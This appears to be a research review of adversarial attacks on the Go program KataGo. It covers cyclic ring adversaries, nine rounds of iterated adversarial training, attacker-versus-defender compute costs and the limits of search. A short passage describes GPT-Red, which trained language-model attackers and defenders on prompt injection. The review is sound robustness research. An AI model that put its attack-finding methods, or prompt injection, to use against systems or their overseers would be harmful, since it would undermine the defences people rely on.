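*Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work on the Alignment Forum, says that new attacks needed more compute than attacks on an undefended KataGo. The totals support this, since the last adversary took about 65 percent more compute than the original one and won less often. But the extra compute needed to train it from an earlier adversary fell to 293 GPU-days, about an eighth of what the original attack had used. The defence therefore mainly hindered attackers starting from scratch and did little to slow one who could train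 an old adversary further.

Tseng and colleagues report in their introduction that further training raised the original adversary's win rate against a defended KataGo from 0 to 92 percent, using 8 percent of the compute spent on the defence. The introduction does not name the network or the number of visits, but the compute figures suggest it was the May 2024 network. The adversary that beat that network had 1,448 GPU-days of training beyond the original, which is 8 percent of the roughly 18,412 GPU-days KataGo had used since the defence began. None of the other cyclic attacks on the official networks gives that ratio. Since this adversary won 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits, the 92 percent must come from games in which KataGo searched less.

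The 8 percent figure makes the defence seem to have used more compute than it did. The 18,412 GPU-days cover all of KataGo's training from December 2022 to May 2024, and well over 99 percent of those games were ordinary self-play. If the special positions took between 0.08 and 0.3 percent of the compute, the defence used only about 15 to 55 GPU-days. By that rough count, the attacker used at least 25 times as much compute as the defender.

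The ratio also depends heavily on how long KataGo had been training. The same calculation gives 41 percent for the May 2023 network, mostly because KataGo had trained for only five months since the defence began. The drop from 41 to 8 percent therefore does not show that the defence got weaker.

### Poor generalisation or too little training?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defence generalises poorly. KataGo learned to stop the rings it had trained on, but it still lost to rings of a different size or shape. In the cyclic attacks on KataGo's official networks, KataGo could have saved its ring by capturing the adversary's weak group inside it in time. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur could do this virtually every time.

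Wu gives more weight to the lack of data. Fights over rings vary in a huge number of ways, including the ring's size, whether it has an eye, how firmly its stones connect, whether the inner group is alive, how many liberties each side has, and whether there is a ko. Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, and professionals find some of them difficult even after a lifetime of study. Self-play covers ordinary races reasonably well but contains few rings, which leaves many gaps. An adversary finds one or two of these gaps, more or less by chance, and its training gives it no incentive to find others once it is winning.

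This account explains the 2024 results well. Wu's new positions closed the gaps that two adversaries had exploited, but the next adversary exploited another. The account also suggests that the defence was too small, because a few tenths of a percent of games, based on a handful of attacks, could not cover so many variations.

The two explanations, too few examples and poor generalisation, are compatible. KataGo needs examples of each variation because it generalises poorly, and it did not get enough of them. If it had learned what a human learns from one or two examples, even this small amount of training would have been enough. The evidence for poor generalisation is stronger because it comes from direct tests against new attacks. Nobody has tested whether the official method would work with, say, ten times as many ring positions. In a separate experiment, Tseng and colleagues used a much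 larger share of attack games and repeated rounds of training, but the resulting program also lost to new attacks.

So far, the weaknesses have not run out as the forum poster hoped they would. The poster was right that the attacks fall into a few categories that people can easily describe. But for KataGo, one of those categories consists of many separate problems, and people's ability to name the category did not help the network learn it.

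### KataGo since May 2024

Wu and other contributors have continued to correct KataGo's blind spots. In a 2026 interview with Lantz, the Go teacher Nate Morse said people on a Discord server for computer Go are eager to see positions that KataGo misreads so they can train it on them. He said these are usually very complicated life-and-death problems. This is a useful way to collect errors that people come across while studying, but it is less likely to find errors that arise only when an opponent deliberately steers the game towards them.

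The project's descriptions of its networks suggest that the work of removing the flaw is unfinished. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page includes a network that competitive users trained privately in 2024. In April 2025, it was probably as strong as the official networks in normal games, or slightly stronger, but the page warns that it might fall behind on fixes for blind spots, which continued through 2025. Two networks of similar strength in normal games can therefore differ in how well they handle known attacks. The page also says that another network, a very small one, may be unusually weak in positions with very large groups or capturing races, even more so than Go networks already are.

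KataGo's official networks have changed a lot since the last published attack. In May 2024, KataGo released the first in a series of larger, stronger networks. Tseng and colleagues did not attack that series because their modified version of KataGo would have needed more programming to run it. In April 2026, the project began using a still larger network, trained by outside contributors, for self-play, and that August it moved to transformers.

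Nobody appears to have published an attack trained against any KataGo network newer than the one from May 2024. This is only weak evidence that the newer networks are safe, because the December 2023 and May 2024 networks also did well against the original adversary, then lost most of their games at 4,096 visits to a new one the team trained. The newer networks may well be harder to beat, since they have had more training on blind spots, but testing this would require training another adversary. The last one needed only 293 GPU-days of extra training, though games against larger networks would take more compute, and someone would first have to adapt the attack software to run those networks.

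## Do repeated rounds of attack and defence produce a robust program?

KataGo's developers added attack positions to its training by hand, a few at a time. Tseng and colleagues worked more systematically. They trained a program against an attack, trained a new attack on the improved program, and repeated this for nine rounds to see whether new attacks would eventually stop working. Any program loses to a strong enough opponent, so they first had to define robustness.

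### Three tests of robustness

Under the team's definition, a program is not human robust if a person of ordinary skill, choosing some moves in its place, would consistently and intentionally get a much better result, such as a win instead of a loss. A hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game can stop it at any point and ask the person to choose those moves.

The observer chooses the moment so that the person doesn't have to guess when the program is about to blunder. The person isn't told how the game continued. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits, such as making unnecessary captures, which can block an attack that a beginner never noticed.

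Training-compute robustness measures how much computing an attacker needs. For a program that uses a fixed amount of computation per move, it is

R(p) = the least compute that trains an adversary to win at least a share 1 − p of its games, using no more computation per move than the program

R(0.5) is the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins half its games against the program. Experiments can only give upper limits on R, because nobody can try every way of training an adversary. Even without an attack, R(0.5) is at most the compute used to train the program, because a copy of the program wins half its games against the original. A successful attack lowers that limit, and the team usually expresses the result as a share of the program's training compute.

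Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more. The researchers compare this with how quickly its results improve against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If the program improves much more slowly against the adversary, extra search is not efficiently correcting the flaw the adversary exploits.

### How the nine rounds worked

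The team numbered the victims v0 to v9 and the adversaries a0 to a9. They started with the 2022 network as v0 and the original cyclic adversary as a0. Each round had two steps:

1. The team trained the previous victim further to produce a new one. It played 18 percent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Training stopped when its win rate against the adversary levelled off.
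2. They then trained the previous adversary further against a frozen copy of the new victim. This stopped when the adversary won most of its games at a chosen number of visits, or when it had used up its compute budget.

The 18 percent share of games against the adversary came from preliminary experiments. A self-play game provides about twice as much training data as a game against the adversary, because the victim learns from both sides' moves. About 90 percent of the training data therefore came from self-play. With 80 percent or less, the victim often became much worse at ordinary Go, and with 95 percent or more, it was slower to learn to stop the attack.

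The point at which the team stopped training each adversary changed during the experiment. The first two trained until they faced victims using 1,024 visits, and the third until it won 75 percent of its training games against a victim using 256 visits. The fourth and fifth improved so slowly that the team stopped them early. After that, the team mostly limited each run to around 250 million training steps, and a6 and a8 never trained against a victim using more than 16 visits. As a final test of v9, the team trained a9 for longer, against a victim using up to 512 visits, but did not train any victim against a9.

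### Who beats whom

Tseng and colleagues then played every adversary against every victim and put the results in a separate grid for each amount of search. This simplified grid shows the general pattern for the first few rounds, with the adversary's win rate in each cell.

| | a0 | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | High | High | High | High |
| v1 | Low | High | High | High |
| v2 | Low | Low | High | High |
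| v3 | Low | Low | Low | High |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right pairs each victim with the adversary trained to beat it. The cell just to the left of the diagonal shows how well the victim did against the adversary it had trained on. Cells further left show whether it could still defend against older attacks.

With at least 16 visits, the victims usually beat all the earlier adversaries. At 256 visits, each new victim quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of its games against the latest adversary, but it rarely reached 100 percent, even against an opponent that plays Go very badly. Every victim remained vulnerable when it used very little search.

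The victims did not forget old defences, although a LessWrong commenter had predicted they might. One likely reason is that their training data still included games from all the earlier rounds, which the team had not planned. The adversaries also kept beating older victims, even though their own training data no longer included games from previous rounds.

If the victims had learned a general defence, the win rates on the diagonal, where each adversary plays the victim it trained on, should have fallen in later rounds. At 16 visits or more, a5, a6 and a8 did poorly in these games. But a9 later beat all of their victims, even at 4,096 visits. The low win rates therefore seem to reflect weak adversaries more than strong defences.

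### The final victim

The adversary a9 won 90 percent of its games against v9, according to the published version of the paper by Tseng and colleagues. They do not say how many visits v9 used in those games. It was probably around 512, the most that a9 faced in training, because a9 won only 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits. At 65,536 visits, a9 still won 42 percent.

The team also trained two adversaries that had never seen v1 to v8, to find out how v9 would do against an attacker that had not followed the whole process. One started from the same early adversary as the gift attack, and the other from the finished original adversary. The team named them the atari adversary and the stall adversary after their habits.

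| Opponent of v9 | Total GPU-days | Share of v9's compute | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | 21,681 | 77 percent | Not reported | 66 percent |
| a9 | 7,337 | 26 percent | Probably 90 percent | 59 percent |
| Stall adversary | 2,434 | 9 percent | 91 percent | 5 percent |
| Atari adversary | 1,401 | 5 percent | 81 percent | 4 percent |

The adversaries all used 600 visits, while the 2022 network used 4,096, the same as v9. Its 66 percent win rate against v9 means that v9 had become somewhat weaker at ordinary Go, by about 107 rating points, though it was still far above human level. The defence may not be responsible for all of that loss, because the team had also switched off several features of KataGo's normal training to keep the experiment simple.

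At 4,096 visits, a9 lowers the upper bound on the compute needed to beat v9 in half its games from 77 to 26 percent of v9's compute. At 512 visits, the atari adversary lowers it to about 5 percent. These two adversaries did not win just by searching more than v9. At 512 victim visits, the atari adversary won 13 percent of its games with no search, and the stall adversary did as well with 64 visits as with 600.

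The defence did make v9 harder for outside attackers to beat when v9 searched more. The original adversary had won 97 percent of its games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits, and neither of the new adversaries got above 5 percent against v9. Both had stopped improving by then, but the original adversary had also stalled before it found a strategy that worked against deep search. Tseng and colleagues therefore don't conclude that v9 is safe from outside attackers at high visit counts, and a9's results show that effective attacks exist.

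### How the rings changed

Every adversary in the experiment won by capturing a ring. What changed most was the group inside it:

- a1 built a small living group inside and got the victim to form a ring with an eye.
- a2 made the inner group very large.
- a4 to a6 used a small inner group at the edge of their own territory. They let the victim invade and cut this group off, which completed the ring.
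- a7 and a8 built inner groups that contained ko fights.
- a9 also tried ko fights, then switched to a diamond of four stones around an empty point.

*Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, describes a game in which a9 beat v9 at 65,536 visits. The adversary completes its diamond near the centre at move 39, and v9 has surrounded it with a ring of stones by move 80. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary lets the ring grow and slowly closes in around it. By move 193 v9 can no longer save the ring, and the adversary captures it at move 231.

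To a person, these attacks all pose the same problem. The player has to notice that the ring is cut off and either connect it to safety or capture something before the ring runs out of liberties. Tseng and colleagues think someone who could stop one of these attacks could almost certainly stop them all.

The atari adversary's ring looks stranger. It relies on bamboo joints, a common shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap:

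```
X X
. .
X X
```

If White plays one of the two empty points, Black plays the other and stays connected. This makes the joint strong in normal play, but connecting also fills a point that may be one of the ring's last liberties.

In the example game on the same page, v9 plays White and makes its first bamboo joint at move 24. A large ring has formed by move 102. The adversary spends more than a hundred moves surrounding it, leaving many of its own stones in atari. At move 217 it threatens to split the joints. V9 connects at moves 218 and 220, then makes the fatal mistake at move 222, and the adversary captures the ring on the next move. V9 could have saved the ring by capturing one of the stones in atari instead. This is a clear failure of human robustness, since an amateur would know not to fill the group's last liberty.

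The stall adversary passes for its first few turns and, in its example game, does not place a stone until move 9. The team does not know how much this helps. Passing may create positions unfamiliar to the network, or it may suit the adversary's style of play near the edge. As White, v9 could sometimes win immediately on komi by answering an early pass with its own, but one of KataGo's default settings prevents this. Changing the setting defeats this version of the attack, though the team expects an adversary trained with the changed setting would have found another attack.

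The group inside the stall adversary's ring is fairly similar to the ones the original adversary built. V9 trained against the original adversary in its first round of defence and then went through eight more rounds. Its failure against the stall adversary therefore supports the view that training on rings only partly corrects KataGo's mistakes.

Some of what it learned did carry over to an unfamiliar adversary, however. The adversary trained against KataGo's December 2023 network won only 5 percent of its games against v9, which had never faced it. The victims became steadily better at beating this adversary up to v4, then stopped improving. This may be because, from about that point, the adversaries in the experiment trained mostly against victims that used little search. The team was not sure that victims could learn much from such weak adversaries.

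### What each side paid

Finding new attacks took far more computing than learning to stop them. These are the costs in V100 GPU-days:

| Round | Training the victim | Training the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 |

Over the nine rounds, the attacks took about 18 times as much compute as the defences, or about 15 times as much without a9, which played no part in training v9. The defence could have used even less compute, because in the first round the victim had stopped improving after 14 GPU-days, but the team kept training it in the hope of reaching a 100 percent win rate. *Adversarial policies in Go* calls defending against any fixed attack "quick and easy".

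A fixed attack is easy to stop because the adversary steers game after game towards the same kind of ring. This gives the victim many examples of the mistake it needs to correct, and the adversary cannot adapt in response.

The next round is much harder for the adversary because its old plan now usually fails, and it has to find a variation that works. In the fourth round, the team moved the adversary too quickly to a victim using 64 visits. The adversary won 3 percent of its games and showed no sign of improving. Starting again at 4 visits worked better, but the team thinks it had already wasted about 420 GPU-days.

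The defender does not necessarily have the advantage, because in this procedure it has to find each attack before it can train against it, and so has to do the computing for both sides. The nine victims and the eight adversaries trained against them before a9 took 4,391 GPU-days, about 94 percent of which went on attacks. An outside attacker needs only one attack that works, and can wait until the defence is finished. The stall adversary, which was trained starting from the original adversary, took 211 GPU-days to reach a 91 percent win rate at 512 visits.

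Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers. The evidence is strong at moderate search, where v9 is already superhuman and both outside attacks succeeded with little compute, but it is less clear at 4,096 visits. The only adversary that beat v9 there was a9, which had trained through all nine rounds, and a real attacker would not normally have access to the intermediate victims. Starting from one of the adversaries that had beaten KataGo's later networks might have been a better test, but the team did not try it.

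The experiment also leaves open whether a much larger defence would work. Training the victims took 282 GPU-days, a little over 1 percent of the compute used to train the 2022 network. Each adversary started from the previous one, so the attacks were probably less varied than nine independent ones would have been. The nine rounds did not make the program robust, but they covered only a small part of the possible attacks.

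### Proposed remedies

Because blocking each fixed attack takes little compute, Tseng and colleagues think that training a Go program on a large enough collection of attacks may fully defend it. This would require a less compute-intensive way to find many different attacks.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (December 2025) describes one possible approach, MADRID, which looks for situations in which a trained agent fails. The paper contrasts it with the attack on KataGo, which required a lot of compute. MADRID uses a quality-diversity search rather than training an adversary. Such a search keeps a varied collection of good solutions instead of only the best one. In Go, a similar search might produce many positions that KataGo misjudges. Some might never arise in a real game, but they could still be useful for training. A search that needs less compute would help attackers too, so the defender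 would gain only if the attacks eventually ran out or the program began to generalise from them.

The team's other main proposal is to make the program learn more from each attack. In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary can describe a kind of input that would cause a failure instead of producing a complete one, and the program trains to avoid failing on anything that fits the description. In latent adversarial training, which *Beyond the Board* also recommends, the adversary changes the network's internal activations directly, and the network trains to answer well despite the changes. A Go network might then learn to resist a family of errors about rings without seeing a game for each one. This would work only if the altered activations resembled those that real attacks produce.

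Tseng and colleagues also suggest defences that change while the program is in use. The program could keep learning while an adversary trains against it, or its operator could look for suspicious patterns in the queries it receives. Either defence would remove the attacker's advantage of practising against a fixed opponent. Neither would do much to protect a program like KataGo, because anyone can download a copy and attack it in private. Methods other than adversarial training might also help, such as training against a population of opponents or aiming directly for an unexploitable strategy.

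Nobody appears to have published a test of these remedies on Go or a similar game since 2025. The closest recent work is on language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained attackers and defenders together on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads. The defenders got steadily better at resisting attacks in tests kept separate from training. Like the Go adversaries, the attackers often settled on a narrow set of strategies. Training them against several defenders at once made their attacks more varied.

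This is encouraging evidence for more varied attacks, but doing well on separate tests doesn't show that a defence will last. V9 also did well against an adversary it had never seen, the one trained on the December 2023 network, but then lost most of its games at 512 visits to adversaries trained against it.

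## Does more search protect the program?

KataGo can look ahead before it moves instead of relying only on its network's first evaluation of a position, much as a language model can reason for longer before it answers. With unlimited search, it would follow every continuation to the end of the game and never make a mistake. In practice, search is limited, and it stops some of the attacks almost completely but only weakens others.

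### How looking ahead corrects a mistake

Suppose KataGo's ring is in danger, but the network rates it as safe, and the search is exploring a move elsewhere. If the search follows that move all the way to the capture of the ring, the network can easily evaluate the board correctly, because the stones are gone. The bad result lowers that move's average value, so visits shift to other moves, one of which may save the ring.

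Tseng and colleagues built an 11 by 11 position with a ring that their transformer program misjudged in this way. Black is winning, but at 512 visits the program gave White a 79.9 percent chance of winning on average. At 2,048 visits that estimate fell to 6.5 percent.

Wang and colleagues tested the 2022 network on ten positions from games it had lost to an earlier version of the cyclic adversary. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win, and KataGo had chosen a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 5,000 visits it preferred a winning move in two of the ten, with 50,000 in five, and with 500,000 in eight.

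This is better evidence than win rates that search improves KataGo's judgement. An adversary might win less often against a deeper search only because it predicts KataGo's moves less accurately, or because KataGo happens to form fewer rings. Wang and colleagues compare the second case to a person who rarely eats poisonous mushrooms because they hate mushrooms.

But the adversary behind those ten positions had trained against KataGo at 256 visits or fewer. The team also took five positions from games the finished adversary had won against KataGo at a million visits. Given a billion visits to find a winning move, KataGo chose a losing one in all five.

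### Why it can search so long and still miss the danger

The search gives few visits to a saving move if the policy head assigns it a very low probability, and a value head that rates the ring as safe does not prompt the search to give it more. KataGo also uses its own network to predict the attacker's replies. If the network rates the ring as safe, it assigns a low probability to moves that fill the ring's liberties, so most of the search's visits go to replies that leave the ring alone.

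The further away the capture is, the more these errors compound. Suppose that at each step only a tenth of the visits follow the move that leads to the capture. A capture three moves away then gets one visit in 1,000, and a capture eight moves away gets one in 100 million. A real search does better because it redirects its visits as results come in, but each extra move still tends to multiply the search required.

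The finished adversary set deeper traps than the earlier version. Wang and colleagues compared 25 wins by the earlier version against KataGo at 1,600 visits with 25 wins by the finished one against KataGo at ten million. In the first group, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it, compared with 8.4 in the second. Six games in the first group had a gap of three moves, while the shortest gap in the second was five. KataGo could solve five of the six three-move positions with 500,000 visits and the sixth with 2.5 million.

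Selection could explain some of this difference, since KataGo escapes the shallow traps when it searches deeply, so the adversary wins only with deep ones. The team thinks this effect is small because the adversary still won about three-quarters of its games at ten million visits.

Later adversaries hid the danger in other ways. The one that beat the May 2024 network connects some of the stones around the ring, which gives them more liberties. KataGo then needs more moves to capture them, so it has to detect the threat sooner. The stall adversary builds long groups near the edge, which leave KataGo many small but profitable moves elsewhere. *Iterated adversarial training* suggests that these moves may draw the search away from the ring at the critical moment. In the example game on that page, KataGo can still save its ring at move 232, but plays at the top of the board instead.

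### Win rates at different amounts of search

The table shows how well each of the main attacks did as its victim searched more. V9 and a9 are the final victim and final adversary from the experiment with nine rounds of attack and defence.

| Attack | Victim | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search | Rating points gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 2022 network | Over 99 percent with none | 15 percent at 8 visits | – |
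| Gift | December 2023 network | 91 percent at 512 | Falls sharply above 1,024 | – |
| Atari | v9 | 81 percent at 512 | 4 percent at 4,096 | 270 |
| Stall | v9 | 91 percent at 512 | 5 percent at 4,096 | 300 |
| Original cyclic | 2022 network | 97 percent at 4,096 | 82 percent at 1 million, 72 percent at 10 million | 40 |
| Cyclic | May 2023 network | 47 percent at 4,096 | 17.5 percent at 100,000 | 55 |
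| Cyclic | December 2023 network | 65 percent at 4,096 | 27 percent at 65,536 | 70 |
| Cyclic | May 2024 network | 75 percent at 4,096 | 56 percent at 65,536 | 35 |
| a9 | v9 | 59 percent at 4,096 | 42 percent at 65,536 | 30 |

The last column shows the average number of Elo points the victim gained each time its visits doubled. The drop in the adversary's win rate is converted into rating points with the Elo formula, then divided by the number of doublings. In the original attack, for example, the adversary's win rate corresponds to a lead of about 620 points at 4,096 visits and 165 at ten million. KataGo therefore gained about 455 points over a little more than eleven doublings, or about 40 per doubling.

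Doubling the visits adds far more points in ordinary play. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2019 KataGo gains about 834 points between 1,600 and 80,000 visits, or roughly 150 per doubling. Against the five attacks at the bottom of the table, the victim gains between a fifth and a half of that. Against the atari and stall adversaries, it gains about twice as much.

These figures are rough, since some of the win rates come from only 40 or 50 games, but they agree with a more direct comparison. Tseng and colleagues measured how much extra search each defended program needed to beat a copy of itself whose search stayed fixed. The programs needed more search than that to beat the strongest adversaries, but they overcame the atari and gift adversaries fairly efficiently.

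### What ten million visits means

The adversary won 36 of 50 games even when KataGo used ten million visits a move. At that setting, KataGo searches about 16,700 times as much as the adversary, which uses 600 visits, and 125 times as much as ELF OpenGo did when that program beat four top professionals. On a powerful home computer, each move would take KataGo over an hour, so a game in which it makes 150 moves would last more than six days.

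With so few games, the true win rate could be from about 58 to 84 percent, compared with about 69 to 91 percent at a million visits. These ranges overlap too much to show that the last tenfold increase in visits helped, but the drop from 97 percent at 4,096 visits is clear.

To finish the games in a reasonable time, the team ran 10 parallel search threads at one million visits and 1,024 at ten million. For a given number of visits, more threads generally make KataGo weaker, because each thread selects the next position to search before the others' results are in. KataGo might therefore have played somewhat better with a single thread, but each move would have taken much longer.

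If KataGo kept gaining 40 points each time its visits doubled, it would need about 160 million visits a move to win half its games against the original adversary. That would take at least 16 hours a move on the same home computer. Nobody has tested whether the trend continues that far.

### Why short traps fail sooner

The pass attack is the easiest for search to stop. A search that tries KataGo's pass and the adversary's pass in reply reaches the end of the game and gets the actual result from the scoring rules, so the value head's overconfident estimate no longer matters.

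The gift attack takes only a few more moves, and the attacker has no obvious way to lengthen the sequence. In a cyclic attack, the attacker can add moves by giving the surrounding groups more liberties or letting the ring grow.

The gift attack also requires KataGo to search the area around the gift enough to rate it worth playing, but not far enough to find what follows. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo plays those instead. If there are none, its search predicts that the adversary will take the gift immediately, so it is more likely to find the problem. Tseng and colleagues think the attacker therefore has to balance the value of moves across the whole board, and do so more precisely as KataGo searches more.

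This would explain the failures that *Positional adversarial training* reports from Pelrine's attempts at the gift attack by hand at 256 and 512 visits. The trained adversary can query KataGo's network and probably balances the board much more accurately than Pelrine could, but it also fails once the search is deep enough.

A cyclic attack has no such conflict, because the attacker benefits when KataGo searches less around the ring and can use threats and profitable moves to draw the search elsewhere. Pelrine's disguised threat against the December 2023 network worked this way at 512 visits, and KataGo played the same losing move when the team gave it 4,096 visits in that position.

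### The adversary's own search

The cyclic adversary does best with between 128 and 600 visits of its own. When Wang and colleagues gave it more visits against KataGo playing with 4,096, its win rate did not rise and may have fallen. They take this as a sign that its strategy does not depend on looking further ahead.

A likely reason is that the adversary's search models KataGo as playing without search. More visits give the adversary a more thorough analysis of a game against that weaker opponent, but don't help it predict when the real KataGo will detect the danger and defend.

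The pass attack shows the same pattern. Against KataGo at 8 visits, extra search did not help the adversary, but simulating KataGo's search did. In another test, an older version of the cyclic adversary, using only 200 visits of its own, won all its games when it simulated KataGo's search exactly and did worse with the simpler predictions. Some of KataGo's apparent gain from more search therefore comes from the adversary modeling it poorly.

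When KataGo searches deeply, simulating its full search takes too much compute, but a partial simulation may still help an adversary. Against KataGo at 8,192 visits, a weakened adversary tended to win more often as it simulated more of KataGo's search, even when the simulation was far smaller than the full search. The trend was uneven, with only 48 games at each setting.

The gift, atari and stall adversaries did not need to search more than their victims to win. With 64 visits, each won at least 55 percent of its games against a victim using 512.

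### What search costs each side

More search increases the compute needed to find an attack, because the attacker has to run the victim's search in every training game. Generating these games takes about eight times as much compute at 4,096 visits a move as at 512. The strongest evidence for this defence is the atari adversary, which stopped improving while it was still losing nearly every game at 4,096 visits.

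An attacker can sometimes save computation by training against a victim that searches less. a9 and the adversaries that beat the December 2023 and May 2024 networks trained against their victims at no more than about 1,000 visits. All three still won a substantial share of games when the victims used 65,536 visits. The gift, atari and stall adversaries trained under similar limits, but their attacks did not carry over to deeper search.

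Tseng and colleagues do not know how to predict which attacks will carry over. The successful adversaries may have had more training in total. They also started from adversaries that could already beat a strong program that used a lot of search, which may have steered them away from fragile tricks. But the stall adversary started from such an adversary too, and the team was surprised when it failed at high visits.

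More search also requires the defender to use extra computation in every game, while an attacker has to train an adversary only once. Going from 4,096 to 65,536 visits takes about 16 times as much computation per move, but it lowered a9's win rate against v9 by only 17 percentage points. Search is still worth using where there is time for it, since it stops the shallower attacks and makes the others less reliable. But it doesn't make the program safe, and Wang and colleagues doubt that search alone could remove the cyclic flaw without a revolution in computer hardware.

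## Why does self-play leave such flaws, and do other methods avoid them?

Idealised self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's training falls short of that ideal in several ways, and researchers have developed other methods meant to come closer. Comparing these methods requires an exact measure of how exploitable a strategy is.

### Measuring exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. For such games, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define exploitability as

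expl(π) = ½ × [max J(a, π₂) − min J(π₁, b)]

Here π₁ and π₂ are the strategies a program uses when it plays first and second, and J is the first player's average result. The maximum is over all opponents a who play first, and the minimum is over all opponents b who play second. Averaging the two cancels any advantage of playing first, so a strategy that no opponent can exploit scores zero.

Suppose someone playing rock-paper-scissors chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games, loses a quarter and ties the rest, for an average of 0.25. Always playing rock averages 0 and always playing scissors averages −0.25, so paper is the best response. The game is the same for both players, so the exploitability is ½ × [0.25 − (−0.25)] = 0.25. Exploitability in this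 game ranges from 0, for someone who plays all three equally often, to 1, for example for someone who always plays rock.

The player who favours rock still gains 0.25 a game against an opponent who always plays scissors. Good results against some opponents are therefore weak evidence of how exploitable a player is.

In Go, an adversary's results give only a lower bound on exploitability. The cyclic adversary won 97.3 percent of games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.946 on this scale if the adversary plays each colour half the time.

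### What idealised self-play promises

The simplest form of self-play always switches to the best response to its latest strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, it cycles endlessly through rock, paper and scissors, and its exploitability is 1 at every step.

Fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951, responds to the average of all the earlier strategies instead. Suppose it starts with rock and changes move whenever two responses are equally good. After ten rounds it has chosen rock four times, paper three times and scissors three times. The best response to that mixture is paper, which gains only 0.1 a game on average. With more rounds the mixture approaches equal thirds, and its exploitability approaches zero. Exploitability also approaches zero in any other two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies. The limit is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do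 better by changing strategy.

### What practical training leaves out

The guarantee for fictitious play covers the average of all the strategies, not the latest one. To play the average, a program would pick one of its earlier versions at random before each game and use it throughout. KataGo plays with a single network because many of its early versions would lose to a beginner.

Dropping the average probably matters less in Go than in rock-paper-scissors, where any predictable player can be beaten, because a perfect Go player would not need to randomise. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that when nothing is hidden, the right move is the one that leads to the best position.

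Fictitious play also assumes that every new strategy is the best possible response. Against a strong Go program, finding even an approximate best response takes a whole training run. In the experiment with nine rounds of attack and defence, each attack took about 570 GPU-days on average. During KataGo's own training, a new network only had to do a little better than the previous one, which was possible without finding that network's worst weakness.

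The most serious gap is probably that the proofs assume the program learns the right choice in every position, while KataGo has seen only a few of them. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, discusses methods that provably get close to an equilibrium if they explore deliberately, but the training they need grows with the number of positions, and Go has far too many. A network has to generalise from the positions it has seen, and the proofs don't guarantee that it will do so correctly for large rings.

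Self-play can also hide a mistake when a ring does appear. Both sides use the same network, so if it rates the ring as safe, the player who could capture it has little reason to try. The ring may then survive, and the game's result seems to confirm the mistake. This would explain why KataGo could play tens of thousands of games with rings and still misjudge them.

Self-play tends to remove flaws, which helps explain how KataGo became superhuman, but a near-copy of KataGo can expose only the weaknesses it can find. Many researchers still expect self-play to remove flaws. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) says that self-play in zero-sum games naturally leads agents to find and fix weaknesses. Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell co-wrote it after working on the attack on KataGo.

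### Do strong players form loops?

A game is non-transitive if A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A. Wang and colleagues describe two views of how much this matters. Balduzzi and colleagues showed in 2019 that self-play may never converge in such games. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that real games like Go become more transitive as skill increases. On that view, self-play might cycle through strategies early on, but a program as strong as KataGo should mostly beat weaker players and lose to stronger ones.

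The cyclic adversary is an exception, because it beats KataGo but loses to novices. But one exception does not refute a claim about how strong players usually compare. Researchers found the adversary by searching for exactly this kind of opponent, and ordinary ratings predict games between professionals and standard Go programs reasonably well.

Loops must also disappear at the top, since nobody can beat a perfect player from a position that the perfect player should win. But KataGo's losses show that a program can be far stronger than any human and still be well short of perfect play. Czarnecki and colleagues may therefore be right about the general shape of Go, but their argument gives little reason to think that any particular program is free of such flaws.

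A developer who tests a program only against its own earlier versions can easily miss loops. Sokota and colleagues compared 22 saved versions of their program for Stratego, a board wargame with hidden pieces, with at least 2,000 games per pair. Later versions generally beat earlier ones, which shows steady progress. But KataGo's networks also improved steadily in games against each other while they all misjudged rings.

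### Attacks before KataGo

Most early attacks on game-playing agents altered what the agent saw. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues instead trained an adversary to win through its own actions in an environment it shared with its victim. Their victims were simulated wrestlers and kickers that performed below human level. Wang and colleagues note that the adversary could often win by causing small changes in the victim's movements. To beat a Go program, an adversary has to make it choose a different move.

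Timbers and colleagues brought this kind of attack to Go with a method called approximate best response. Like the attack on KataGo, it used the victim's network to predict the victim's moves and played against the victim as the victim's search increased. Their adversary won 90 percent of games against a private copy of AlphaZero when it played without search and 65 percent when it used 800 visits. With equal numbers of games as each colour, those rates imply an exploitability of at least 0.8 and 0.3, respectively.

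Wang and colleagues estimate that the copy at 800 visits played at least as well as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman. This was already good evidence that self-play could leave a very strong program exploitable. But the program was private, so outsiders could not examine the flaw or try to exploit it.

In 2022, Lan and colleagues attacked KataGo differently, by adding two carefully chosen moves to a position. KataGo then played badly when it used fewer than 50 visits. The two moves barely changed its estimate of its winning chances at 800 visits, so the position had not become much harder to win.

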